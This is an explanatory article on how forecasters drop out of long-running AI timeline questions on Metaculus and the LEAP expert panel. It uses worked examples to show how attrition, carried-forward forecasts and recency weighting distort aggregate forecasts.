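# Forecaster attrition on long-running AI forecasting questions

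## What does it mean to stop participating in a long-running AI forecast?

Forecaster attrition is the loss of forecasters from a question after they have made at least one forecast on it. Hardly anyone has time to leave a question that closes next month, but questions about artificial intelligence can stay open for decades. Someone who gave a careful answer in 2020 may since have changed jobs or forgotten the question. Readers usually see only the aggregate, a single forecast that combines many people's, which doesn't show how many of the contributors are still paying attention.

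### Two examples

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast future events and are scored for accuracy. One of its questions, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020 and closes on 24 December 2199. Forecasters answer with a probability distribution over dates up to the end of 2199, with any remaining probability assigned to later dates. By autumn 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast, and Metaculus's aggregate forecast had a median of 8 November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

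The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI specialists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records, called superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Superforecasters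 also gave a probability of 80%, but a year of 2047.

The twenty-year gap between the two medians does not measure attrition, because the people differ, the definitions differ, and the LEAP year is the year in which a majority would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the year the system arrives. If the sceptics leave the panel over the next two decades and nobody replaces them, a majority would agree sooner, so their departure could change the outcome as well as the forecast.

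### From individual forecasts to an aggregate

Suppose five people expect AGI in 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2090. Their mean is late 2046, largely because of the 2090 answer. Their median, the middle answer, is 2035, and it would still be 2035 if the last person had answered 2190. Most published AI forecasts use some form of median for this reason.

Metaculus continuously computes an aggregate called the Community Prediction. It is a median of each person's most recent forecast, with more weight on newer forecasts and bots left out by default. A person's most recent forecast is their standing forecast, and it counts until they change or withdraw it, or until it expires. LEAP has no standing forecasts. Each round collects new answers, and the published median includes only the people who answered in that round.

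### Ways of being absent

Forecasters can stop participating in several ways, which affect the aggregate differently. Someone on a platform may never return to a standing forecast, or may withdraw it. Someone on a panel may skip a round and answer the next one. People on either may also leave for good. Only this last group are leavers in the full sense, but nobody can identify them at the time, because a long gap and a permanent departure look the same until the person comes back. Any count of leavers therefore depends on the chosen cut-off, such as a year of silence or several missed rounds in a row.

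Inactivity is harder to interpret on a forecasting platform than in a survey. A panelist who skips a survey round has given no answer for that round. A platform user who hasn't changed a forecast for three years may have reviewed it last week and seen no reason to update it, or may have forgotten it. The record is the same in either case. Metaculus acknowledged this difficulty when it added a button for resubmitting an unchanged forecast, noting in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* that some forecasts "stay current and others grow stale".

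An example from outside AI suggests what can and can't be inferred from an unchanged forecast. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page, one user gave a 57% chance that Iran would announce its exit from the nuclear deal before 1 January 2025. The user entered this forecast on 31 October 2023 and never updated it. With a month to go, the consensus was 1%. The user may have abandoned the forecast, or may have held a stubborn minority view, since the consensus had fallen by only 7 points and the forecast was already 49 points above it when it was made. The deadline makes the minority view less likely, because someone who thought the announcement likely over fourteen months should have lowered their forecast a long way after thirteen months passed without it. The same inference can't be made on a question about AGI that closes in 2199, because someone who forecast 2060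 in 2020 could easily still hold that opinion.

### What happens to the forecast of someone who goes quiet

Metaculus explains withdrawal in its FAQ with an example of a five-day question and three forecasters. Alex forecasts 80% and stays throughout. Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws at the end of day 3. Cedar joins on day 2 and forecasts 20%. The last row of the table, added here to the Metaculus example, shows what the median would have been if Bailey had stopped visiting without withdrawing. Both aggregate rows leave out the extra weight Metaculus gives newer forecasts.

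| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bailey | 60% | 60% | 60% | – | – |
| Cedar | – | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Aggregate, Bailey withdraws | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Aggregate, Bailey goes quiet | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Bailey is a leaver, Alex is a stayer and Cedar is a joiner. A withdrawal applies only from the moment it is made, so Bailey's 60% forecast stays in the history for days 1 to 3. Bailey keeps the score earned on those days and earns nothing afterwards.

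If the same three people belonged to a survey panel with a new round every day, and Bailey stopped answering after day 3, the day 4 median would be 50% instead of the platform's 60%, because a survey round doesn't carry forward earlier forecasts. Neither figure is necessarily right. Ideally, the median would include Bailey's current opinion, and with Alex at 80% and Cedar at 20%, it could be anything from 20% to 80%, depending on what Bailey now thinks.

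Metaculus uses a feature called auto-withdrawal to limit how long a forecast counts without being updated or reaffirmed. It announced changes to the feature on its news page on 18 June 2025. As of 20 November 2026, Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. Users get a reminder email beforehand and can change the percentage in their settings. They can also reaffirm a forecast after it has lapsed, but the gap does not count towards their score.

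By default, a forecast expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime. This is fairly strict for most questions, since a forecast lapses after about five weeks on a one-year question and after a year on a ten-year question. But the rule has the least effect on the longest questions, where forecasters have the most time to leave. The general AI question has a lifetime of more than 179 years, and the Metaculus FAQ mentions no upper limit on the expiry period, so a forecast made in December 2026 would by default stand for nearly 18 years, until late 2044. The aggregate gives a 75% chance that the system will have arrived by October 2036, so in all likelihood the question will be over before a forecast made today expires. The same goes for a companion question with an easier standard, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020),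 which runs from January 2020 to January 2200.

### Carrying forward

Carrying a forecast forward means treating a leaver's last forecast as their present view. Someone who forecast 2045 in 2021 and has not returned since is still counted as expecting 2045 today. Metaculus does this automatically with every standing forecast. A survey analyst can do it by hand, by copying a panelist's old answer into the round they missed.

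Date questions make this riskier, because some of the dates in an old forecast can pass. Suppose the same woman had put 15% of her probability on dates before 2026, and those dates have passed without the event happening. If she were still following the question, she would have moved that 15% to later dates, but a standing forecast does not change by itself. This may have happened on Metaculus, where 91 people had forecast when a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project toward AGI would begin. In autumn 2026 the aggregate still had a quarter of its probability on dates before 10 July 2026. Old forecasts would produce that pattern, but so would forecasters who believe such a project has already begun and are waiting for Metaculus to confirm it. The aggregate alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

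### Composition effects

In the table, the aggregate fell from 70% to 60% and then to 50% in four days, even though no one changed their mind. Cedar's arrival caused the first drop and Bailey's withdrawal caused the second. A change like this, which comes from who is counted and not from revised opinions, is called a composition effect.

Real AI forecasts mix composition effects with changes of mind. In late October 2025, a listing on the page of Anthony's question gave June 2033 as the median for the general AI question. About a year later, the median was November 2030. Many forecasters may well have moved their dates earlier because of news about AI. But the number of forecasters also rose, from about 1,800 to about 1,900, and some earlier forecasters may have withdrawn. A hundred new forecasters is a small addition to 1,800, but the newest forecasts carry the most weight, so it's unclear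 from their number alone how much of the shift they caused.

One way to remove the composition effect is to compare only people who answered on both dates, called a matched panel. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for a LEAP question about AI's impact by 2040, which it asked panelists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The answers use a scale of technological importance on which electricity ranks at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both rounds, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. People joining or leaving the panel cannot explain these rises, because the same people answered both times. However, a matched panel does not show how the people who answered only in 2025 would have changed their forecasts.

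### Missing at random

Any conclusion about absent forecasters requires an assumption about them, usually that they are missing at random. This means that, among people with the same recorded information, leaving is unrelated to the forecast they would now give. Despite the name, some people can still be more likely to leave than others.

An invented panel has 20 computer scientists, who on average expect AGI in 2035, and 20 economists, who on average expect it in 2055, so the overall mean is 2045. Ten of the computer scientists and two of the economists then leave. If the average within each group stays the same, the overall mean rises to about 2048, even though nobody has changed their mind. The leavers differ from the stayers, since most of them are computer scientists with early dates. They can still be missing at random, provided that the computer scientists who left have much the same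 views, on average, as those who stayed, and likewise for the economists. The organiser can then easily correct the mean by restoring the original balance between the two groups, because everyone's profession is known.

Suppose instead that the ten computer scientists left because they had come to expect AGI by 2030 and had gone to work for AI companies, with no time for surveys. Profession no longer accounts for the difference, and giving the remaining computer scientists more weight would bring back a date of 2035 that the absent ten no longer believe in. Having each person's earlier forecasts helps somewhat, because the organiser can then compare computer scientists who gave similar dates last year. But the organiser must still assume that, after their last answer, the leavers' views changed in the same way as those of similar people who stayed. The records would be the same in either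 version of the story, because nobody collected the ten forecasts that would distinguish them.

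## How many forecasters stop, and why?

LEAP has the most useful attrition counts of any AI forecasting project, but they cover less than a year. Evidence on longer periods comes from surveys on other subjects, mainly economics.

### Completions on LEAP

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's Working Paper 5, describes a panel that started in June 2025 and sends out a survey, or wave, roughly once a month. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and panelists explain each forecast in writing. Experts who complete all twelve surveys in a typical year earn $2,000, or about $167 a survey. Superforecasters who do the same earn $1,000, or about $83 a survey, and members of the public earn $8 a survey. Someone who skips a survey loses only that survey's payment.

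The institute's recruiting lists held 4,013 experts, and 280 of them completed at least one survey. The other 93% never started, so they don't count towards attrition. Including experts who came by other routes, such as referrals, 339 completed at least one of the first three waves.

Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. The first percentage can't be right for experts alone. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents, so a 23% fall would mean that about 360 experts answered the first wave, but only 339 answered any of the three. Both percentages fit the figures for all participants, including the public. Total completions would then have fallen from about 1,760 to 1,357 and then to about 1,300. Between the first two waves, expert completions would have fallen by at most 18%, and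 the public's by a quarter or slightly more.

The table gives the counts by group. The Wave 3 counts come from applying the percentage fall that Murphy and colleagues give for each group to that group's Wave 2 count.

| Group | Completed at least one of Waves 1–3 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 3 as a share of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 59 | 87% |
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 60 | 79% |
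| Policy experts | 119 | 97 | 90 | 76% |
| Industry experts | 76 | 57 | 54 | 71% |
| All experts | 339 | 277 | 263 | 78% |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 56 | 93% |
| Public | 1,400 | 1,022 | 983 | 70% |

Between Waves 2 and 3, the number of economists fell by one and the number of policy experts by seven, which are too few people to rank the professions by attrition. The gap between superforecasters and experts is large enough to take more seriously. These figures are all net, so a panelist who returns after missing a wave cancels out one who leaves. Completions fell a little further in Wave 3 instead of recovering, which suggests that holidays during Wave 2 (18 August to 15 September) don't explain much of the early fall.

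The Forecasting Research Institute's matched panel consists of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, which took place in spring 2026. At most 399 people completed Wave 1, so at least 66% of them answered again about nine months later. Some of the rest may have skipped Wave 8 without dropping out.

The loss also seems to have slowed. About 319 experts and superforecasters completed Wave 3, about 5% fewer than Wave 2. If that rate had continued, about 250 would have completed Wave 8, but at least 264 did. The average loss between Waves 3 and 8 was therefore less than 4% a wave. At 4% a wave, the panel would halve after about a year and a half of monthly surveys.

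There is no similar figure for the summer of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a summary of Wave 10, gives the panel's forecasts but not the number of respondents. Murphy and colleagues said they would monitor attrition and check whether it biases the results, so the institute may publish more about attrition.

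### Forecasters on Metaculus

Metaculus shows how many people have forecast on each question. The count is about 1,900 for the general AI question and, on Metaculus's own listing, about 1,700 for Anthony's question about weakly general AI. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many of them have recently updated or reaffirmed their forecasts. Without one, the attrition rate on the best-known AGI questions is unknown.

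The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported 747 forecasters on Anthony's question, up from about 20 early on. Around 950 more have joined since that article, making up more than half of the current total of about 1,700. This growth is compatible with almost any amount of attrition, because the total could still be 1,700 if 700 of the first 747 had lost interest without withdrawing their forecasts.

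### Participation in surveys outside AI

The European Central Bank's (ECB's) Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects quarterly forecasts of the euro-area economy, has a much longer record than any AI panel. In *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 25 years of its inflation forecasts. More than 130 forecasters had taken part since the survey began, but over half did not participate regularly. Many stopped for long stretches and then came back. Even the 16 forecasters with the most submissions, whom Johnson and colleagues chose for their main analysis, had long gaps.

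These people forecast the economy professionally, so there is little reason to expect steadier participation over a similar period from a panel of volunteers and part-time forecasters predicting AI. The ECB record also suggests that a simple count of leavers would be misleading. If a year of silence counted as leaving, a forecaster with two gaps of at least a year would be counted as leaving twice and rejoining twice.

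The German Internet Panel is a closer comparison for the first few waves of a panel. It is a general survey based at the University of Mannheim, with a new wave every two months. Of the members who registered in 2012, 1,483 completed the first wave that September and 1,171 completed the second, a fall of 21%. The third wave had 1,238 respondents, so at least 67 people had missed the second wave without leaving. The seventh wave, a year after the first, had 1,100. LEAP's early fall therefore looks fairly ordinary for a new panel. In both panels, most of the loss came between the first and second waves, when people who had agreed to join found out what taking part involved.

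Published response rates can make a panel look more stable than it is. When Pew Research Center surveyed its American Trends Panel in August 2024, 5,410 of the 5,961 panelists it sampled answered, a rate of 91%. That rate covers only the people sampled for one survey, so it doesn't show how many members had already left. The German Internet Panel instead calculates its response rate as a share of all its original members, including any who have died or moved abroad. Its rate was between 70% and 77% for the second to sixth waves.

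### Effort and pay

The institute tells LEAP's experts to expect each survey to take 30 to 40 minutes. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. These times are probably too low, because the timer pauses when a panelist leaves the page, even to look something up. At twelve surveys a year, these times come to about 9 hours for an expert and 18 for a superforecaster. The pay works out to about $227 an hour for the median expert, $56 for the median superforecaster and $17 for the median member of the public.

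Superforecasters lost the smallest share of their members, even though they spent twice as long as experts for half the pay. The most likely explanation is that most of them had qualified by outperforming thousands of others in a long forecasting tournament, and people who tire of forecasting would have dropped out of that tournament before LEAP could invite them. The public group lost the largest share of its members, and it had the shortest surveys and the lowest pay.

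Pay may still affect how long forecasters stay. Experts might leave much faster at $1,000 a year, and superforecasters might stay even longer at $2,000. To find out, the institute would have to vary pay randomly within a group. The experiments Murphy and colleagues describe test question wording, question order, and the default answers on the screen.

Some people put in less effort before they stop, or without ever stopping. After the first three waves, the institute excluded 2 experts and 35 members of the public who had averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per written explanation. If the institute had only counted completed surveys, they would have been classed as still participating. Such low effort would be harder to detect on a platform, where nobody has to explain a forecast.

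### Distant rewards and weak feedback

LEAP offers prizes for accuracy on top of the fee, but a panelist can win one only after a question has an answer. The first questions were due to resolve at the end of 2025, while others are about 2030 or 2040. For someone who discounts the future at 5% a year, a $100 prize paid at the end of 2030 is worth about $82 in December 2026, and one paid at the end of 2050 is worth about $31. A sensible forecaster would reduce these values further for the chance that nobody is left to pay. When Murphy and colleagues described LEAP in November 2025, they planned to run surveys for another three years, but the panel's AGI question is about what panelists will agree on before 2100.

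LEAP has several ways around this problem. Panelists earn the fee for each survey as it happens, and the institute awards prizes for the best written explanations in every wave. It also plans to score some forecasts by comparing them with other panelists' forecasts, which would remove the wait, though no question in the first three waves was scored this way. Under its rules, answering a question never reduces a panelist's chance of a prize, so nobody has to skip a hard question to protect their score.

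Metaculus gives forecasters less reason to return to a long question. Because the old forecast keeps counting, returning improves their score only if the new forecast is better. Someone who expects to move a date from 2041 to 2039 may reasonably decide the update isn't worth the trouble. On the two general AI questions, the reminder email would by default take about 18 years to arrive, so it hardly helps.

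Forecasters on long-running questions also get little feedback. Someone who forecasts AGI in 2060 may never learn how good the forecast was, whereas someone who forecasts next month's inflation finds out soon. People probably lose interest in a task when they can't tell whether they are doing it well, but there is no direct evidence that this drives AI forecasters away. The institute plans to show LEAP panelists how their earlier forecasts turned out, and says it wants to learn whether this makes later forecasts more accurate. If it gave feedback to a random half of the panel first, it could also test whether feedback affects retention.

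### Changing jobs

A forecaster who changes jobs may lose the email address that receives the invitations or join an employer that restricts outside forecasting. NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), from a survey-methods project at the University of Michigan, separates people a study can no longer locate from people who don't respond even though the study has valid contact details for them. Researchers try to prevent the first problem by updating contact details between waves. This matters more when participants move often, as AI researchers do.

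Some LEAP panelists had already made such moves before they enrolled. The institute found them through computer science publications but reclassified them as industry experts because they were by then working at AI companies. In Wave 3, 71% of industry experts were still answering, the lowest share of any profession. Economists had the highest share, at 87%, and about four in five of them are professors, who tend to stay in one place.

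Job changes probably explain little of that difference, though, because few people change jobs over three surveys. Industry experts may be busier. They may also have information they can't share, and Murphy and colleagues mention that several panelists waive questions for this reason. These panelists still complete the survey, so the completion count doesn't show that their forecasts are missing, even though they may know more than most about the answers.

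The mix of causes would change over decades. Almost everyone who forecast on an AGI question in 2020 will have changed jobs or retired by 2050, and some will have died. Paying people more or shortening the survey would not prevent these departures.

### Uncertainty

The best-documented cause, from research in economics, is macroeconomic uncertainty. López-Pérez (2016), in *Does uncertainty affect non-response to the European Central Bank's survey*, found that fewer forecasters replied to the survey when uncertainty rose, and more replied when it fell. The effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. López-Pérez concluded that it may be wrong to assume that the survey's data are missing at random.

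Johnson and colleagues similarly found that participation in the same survey was least stable during periods of economic stress, when forecasters also disagreed most. This is supporting evidence but not an independent test, because both studies use the ECB's data.

Neither pattern shows why forecasters stop answering. An uncertain forecaster may need more time to produce an answer, or may not want to submit a number they have little basis for. Letting forecasters express doubt doesn't seem to be enough to keep them answering, because the ECB survey already lets them assign probabilities to a full range of outcomes. If the most uncertain forecasters stop, those who remain will be more confident than the full group. Central Banking's *Overconfident forecasters may be ‘overrepresented’ in ECB survey*, a news report on an earlier version of López-Pérez's study, describes this as a risk for the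 ECB.

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI forecasters behave the same way, so any application to AI is an inference. Fast progress could have the same effect as an economic crisis, because it makes old assumptions unreliable and forces people to think again. This can happen quickly, as it did with a Wave 8 question based on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. The median expert had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

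Some panelists would enjoy rethinking their forecasts after such a result, and others might decide they had nothing useful left to say. If the second reaction were more common, an AI panel would shrink just when policymakers most wanted its opinion. The aggregate could also look too certain, because the people with the widest ranges would be missing. Its median might move earlier, later or not at all, since very unsure forecasters can have early or late central estimates.

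The effect may be weaker in LEAP than in the ECB survey. News about AI attracts attention, so it may bring forecasters back as well as put them off. LEAP also pays people to answer, and at least two-thirds of its original experts and superforecasters were still answering after nine months of rapid progress. But that figure doesn't show whether those who stopped were the least certain. The institute could check this with its existing data. On many questions, panelists give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median, so it could compare the ranges of those who skipped the next wave with the ranges of those who answered it.

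## What happens to an aggregate as its forecasters leave?

Once some forecasters have left, an organiser can average only those who remain, or carry the leavers' last forecasts forward and average everyone. Either result usually differs from what the full group's average would be today. For a mean, the size of the error follows from simple algebra.

### Dropping the leavers

Let *s* be the share of forecasters who have left, *S* the stayers' average forecast today, and *L* the average forecast the leavers would give today if someone could reach them. The mean for the whole group is then (1 − *s*)*S* + *sL*. An organiser who drops the leavers publishes *S* instead, and the difference is

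error from dropping leavers = *s* × (*S* − *L*)

The composition effect on a mean equals the share of forecasters who left times the gap between the stayers' and leavers' average current views, so the error is large only if both are large. If half a panel leaves but the leavers agree with the stayers on average, their departure doesn't shift the mean. If 5% leave, a 20-year gap in expected AGI dates shifts the mean by one year. In LEAP, about 22% of the experts who completed at least one of the first three waves didn't complete the third, so a ten-year gap between them and the experts who did would shift a mean date by about 2.2 years.

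Most of what follows uses an invented example. A hundred people forecast the probability that AI reaches some milestone by 2040. Fifty optimists say 60% and fifty sceptics say 20%, so the mean is 40%. Over the next year, 10 optimists and 30 sceptics leave. Good results from AI labs that year raise everyone's estimate by 10 percentage points, including the estimates of those who left, which nobody records.

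| Group | People | First forecast | View a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists who stay | 40 | 60% | 70% |
| Optimists who leave | 10 | 60% | 70% |
| Sceptics who stay | 20 | 20% | 30% |
| Sceptics who leave | 30 | 20% | 30% |

The mean view of all 100 people is now 50%. The 60 stayers average 56.7%, so dropping the leavers makes the aggregate 6.7 points too high. The formula gives the same result, because the leavers would now average 40%, which is 16.7 points below the stayers, and they make up 40% of the panel, so the error is 0.4 × 16.7 = 6.7 points. An organiser who knew which camp each person started in could weight the stayers to get back to 50%. Without that kind of information, nobody can calculate the error from the panel's records, because the organiser didn't collect *L*.

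### Keeping their old forecasts

If the organiser carries the leavers' forecasts forward, the error no longer depends on how the leavers differ from the stayers. It depends on how far the leavers have changed their minds since they last answered:

error from carrying forward = −*s* × (change in leavers' average view)

In the example, the leavers' old forecasts average 30% and miss a 10-point rise. Averaging them with the stayers' new forecasts gives 46%, which is too low by 4 points, or 40% of that rise.

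Carrying forward the leavers' last forecasts is therefore more accurate when their current opinions are closer to their old ones than to the stayers' current ones, and dropping them is more accurate when the reverse is true. Here the leavers' opinions have moved 10 points and are 16.7 points from the stayers', so carrying forward is more accurate. If everyone's estimate had risen by 20 points instead, dropping the leavers would still give an error of 6.7 points, but carrying their forecasts forward would give an error of 8.

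Both arguments apply to AI to some extent. Optimists and sceptics about AI may disagree for reasons that last for years, which favours keeping a missing sceptic's forecast. But the evidence about AI changes quickly, and a leaver's views can move further from their last recorded forecast as the years pass. That forecast is probably a decent substitute for their current view a few months after they leave, but a poor one after ten years.

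### Medians can jump

There is no equally simple formula for a median. A median resists a few extreme answers, but it can still shift when the balance between two camps of forecasters changes.

In the example, the stayers' median is 70%, because 40 of the 60 are optimists. The median for all 100 people would be 50%, halfway between the 50th answer (30%) and the 51st (70%). Dropping the leavers therefore makes the median wrong by 20 percentage points, three times the error in the mean.

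A single departure can move the median sharply. If 50 forecasters say 70% and 50 say 30%, the loss of one forecaster at 30% moves the median from 50% to 70%, but the mean only from 50% to 50.2%. The median then stays at 70% however many more of the lower group leave. Real forecasts rarely split so neatly, and the median moves more smoothly when many forecasts are near the middle.

There is some evidence on single departures from short yes-or-no questions. For Metaculus Journal's *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction*, an employee recalculated the Community Prediction without each forecaster in turn and compared the Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. More than 90% of removals changed the score by no more than 2%, but even on questions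 with over 100 forecasters, removing one person could change it by 5–10%. Some people whose forecasts were very close to the aggregate had a large effect, probably because a forecast at the median keeps it from moving when later forecasts arrive.

### Reading a trend from a changing panel

People often care more about whether AGI forecasts are getting earlier than about the exact date. When forecasters leave a panel, its average can move even if nobody has changed their mind, or stay the same even if everybody has.

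Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, documented the problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of US economic forecasters. They warned against the usual practice of treating a series of averages as a record of changing expectations, because such a series mixes changes in individual forecasts with changes in who answered. Their warning applies when nobody knows what determines who takes part, as is normally the case with volunteers forecasting AI.

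The mixture is easy to separate on paper. For any two rounds of a survey, the change in the mean is the sum of three parts:

- the average change among people who answered both times;
- the joiners' share of the second round, times the gap between their average and the stayers' in that round;
- the leavers' share of the first round, times the gap between the stayers' average and theirs in that round.

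The example has no joiners. The stayers' average rose 10 points, from 46.7% to 56.7%. The leavers made up 40% of the first round and averaged 16.7 points below the stayers, so their departure added another 6.7 points to the aggregate. An observer who saw only the two aggregates, 40% and then 56.7%, would report a rise of 16.7 points, although each stayer had moved by 10.

If bad results from AI labs had lowered everyone's estimate by 6.7 points, the stayers' average would have fallen from 46.7% to 40%, and the published average would have been 40% in both rounds. A reader would conclude that opinion was stable, although all 100 people had become more sceptical.

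An organiser who has kept each person's answers can calculate all three parts, because they use only forecasts that people gave. A trend is therefore easier to correct than a level. In the example, the stayers' records show the correct 10-point rise for the whole group, even though their average of 56.7% is wrong. The rise is correct only because the leavers changed their minds by the same amount, which the organiser can't confirm from the records.

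Engelberg and colleagues recommended following individuals' forecasts over time. For anyone who still wants an average as a simplification, they recommended using a group whose membership stays fixed, as in a matched panel. Individual records also show how much the changes varied. On LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040, the matched experts' average rose slightly, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants had raised their forecast by more than one level of technological importance and 11% had lowered theirs by more than one, so many of the larger changes cancelled out.

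Fixed groups shrink over time. If LEAP lost 4% of its original members every month, a group fixed at the start would keep only about 23% of them after three years. In the ECB survey, even the most frequent participants had long gaps. An organiser can include more people by comparing each round only with the one before it, using those who answered both, and adding up the changes. But this assumes that at each step, those who left would have changed their forecasts like those who stayed, and small errors can build up over dozens of steps.

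Who is in the group also affects how much uncertainty an aggregate shows. Johnson and colleagues point out that a combined forecast can become wider or narrower simply because someone with an unusual or very uncertain forecast has joined or left. They are writing about inflation forecasts, whose combined width central banks use to judge risk, but the arithmetic is the same for AI. Take the five people from earlier who expected AGI in 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2090. If the last one leaves, the median moves by only two and a half years, to mid-2032, but the range shrinks from 62 years to 22, and nobody left in the group expects AGI after 2050. Someone who saw only the group's forecasts might think a late arrival had become much less likely.

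### Recency weighting on Metaculus

According to its FAQ, Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight by numbering the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and giving the *i*-th oldest a weight proportional to *e* to the power √*i*. Among 100 forecasts, the oldest has a relative weight of about 2.7, the 25th oldest about 148, and the newest about 22,000. Metaculus chose a recency-weighted median so that the aggregate would respond to big changes in opinion but stay fairly insensitive to outliers.

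Suppose the 60 stayers in the example all updated after the leavers made their last forecasts, with optimists and sceptics updating in no particular order. The leavers' forecasts are then numbers 1 to 40, and together they hold about 1.5% of the weight. The weighted mean is 98.5% of 56.7 plus 1.5% of 30, or about 56.3%, which is almost the same as the 56.7% from dropping the leavers altogether.

| How the organiser treats the leavers | Mean | Median |
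|---|---|---|
| Includes their true present views | 50% | 50% |
| Drops them | 56.7% | 70% |
| Carries their old forecasts forward, with equal weights | 46% | 45% |
| Carries their old forecasts forward, with Metaculus's weights | 56.3% | 70% |

Recency weighting solves the problem of stale forecasts by bringing back most of the composition effect. If *a* is the share of the weight on the leavers' old forecasts, the error in the mean is

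error = (*s* − *a*) × (*S* − *L*) − *a* × (change in leavers' average view)

This is the error from dropping the leavers when *a* is zero, and the error from carrying them forward with equal weights when *a* equals *s*. In the example, the two parts cancel when *a* is 25%, and the weighted mean is exactly 50%. Finding the right *a* requires knowing what the leavers now think, so no fixed rule can get it right on every question.

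The order in which stayers update also makes a large difference. If the 20 remaining sceptics updated last, they would hold about 69% of the weight, and the weighted mean would be about 42% and the weighted median 30%. If they had instead updated just before the 40 optimists, with everyone's views unchanged, the weighted mean would be about 67% and the weighted median 70%. Forecasters who update often will usually be among the most recent and so carry more weight. A careful forecaster who checks the question every month but sees no reason to change will lose weight along with the leavers unless they reaffirm their forecast.

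A forecast loses weight only when other people forecast after it, not as time passes, as a Metaculus employee points out in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. This matters most on questions that few people visit. On the question about a Manhattan- or Apollo-style AGI project, which 91 people had answered, the ten newest forecasts would hold about 45% of the weight if all 91 still stood, whether those ten were a week old or two years old.

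The weights also help explain why a quarter of the probability on that question was on dates that had already passed. The older half of the forecasts would hold only about 4% of the weight, too little to account for that quarter alone. Either few people had updated recently, or some recent updates came from people who believed the project had already begun.

Other recency rules treat leavers differently. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) describes two simple rules, one that reduces the weight of older forecasts exponentially and one that keeps only the most recent 20%. The 20% rule would give no weight to the 40 leavers in the example or to 40 of the stayers.

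Hassoun and colleagues developed a method that estimates when the pattern of forecasts changed. It weights each forecast by the estimated probability that it came after the most recent change. On a 2017 Metaculus question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, the method found a likely change in early August. By October, forecasts made after the change had weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones had weights below 0.25. In a test on 650 Metaculus questions, the method outperformed the standard ones.

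This approach makes sense if forecasts change because of news, but the data didn't record who made each forecast, so the method can't distinguish a response to news from a change in who is forecasting. If a popular podcast sent a few hundred AI optimists to a question in one week, their forecasts could look like a response to new evidence, and the method could reduce the weight of everyone who had forecast earlier.

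### How many forecasters the aggregate reflects

Because the weights are so uneven, a Metaculus question with 1,600 forecasters has a much smaller effective number of forecasters. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large on average, the effective number is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights, this equals the number of people.

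For Metaculus's weights, integrals give a good approximation to both sums when *n*, the number of standing forecasts, is large:

sum of the weights ≈ 2(√*n* − 1) × *e*^√*n*

sum of the squared weights ≈ (√*n* − ½) × *e*^(2√*n*)

Squaring the first and dividing by the second cancels the exponential terms, which leaves

effective number ≈ 4(√*n* − 1)² / (√*n* − ½)

When *n* is 1,600, √*n* is 40, and the effective number is 4 × 39² / 39.5, or about 154. The newest 160 forecasts, a tenth of the total, have about 88% of the weight. The effective number is roughly four times √*n*, so doubling it takes four times as many forecasters.

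The general AI question has had about 1,900 forecasters. If all their forecasts still stood, the effective number of forecasts would be about 168. The newest 59 or so would hold half the weight, and the oldest 1,000 would together hold less than five millionths of the total weight. If withdrawals had left only 1,200 forecasts standing, the effective number would be about 133. The default expiry period of nearly 18 years matters less than it first appears, because a forecast has almost no influence once several hundred newer ones have arrived.

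Under these weights, a few dozen recently active people can largely determine the aggregate, but we can't tell from the weights who those people are. They could include both someone who joined yesterday and someone who joined in 2020 and updated yesterday. The newest 160 forecasts might come from a shrinking core of regulars or from a steady supply of newcomers who have never seen the regulars' arguments.

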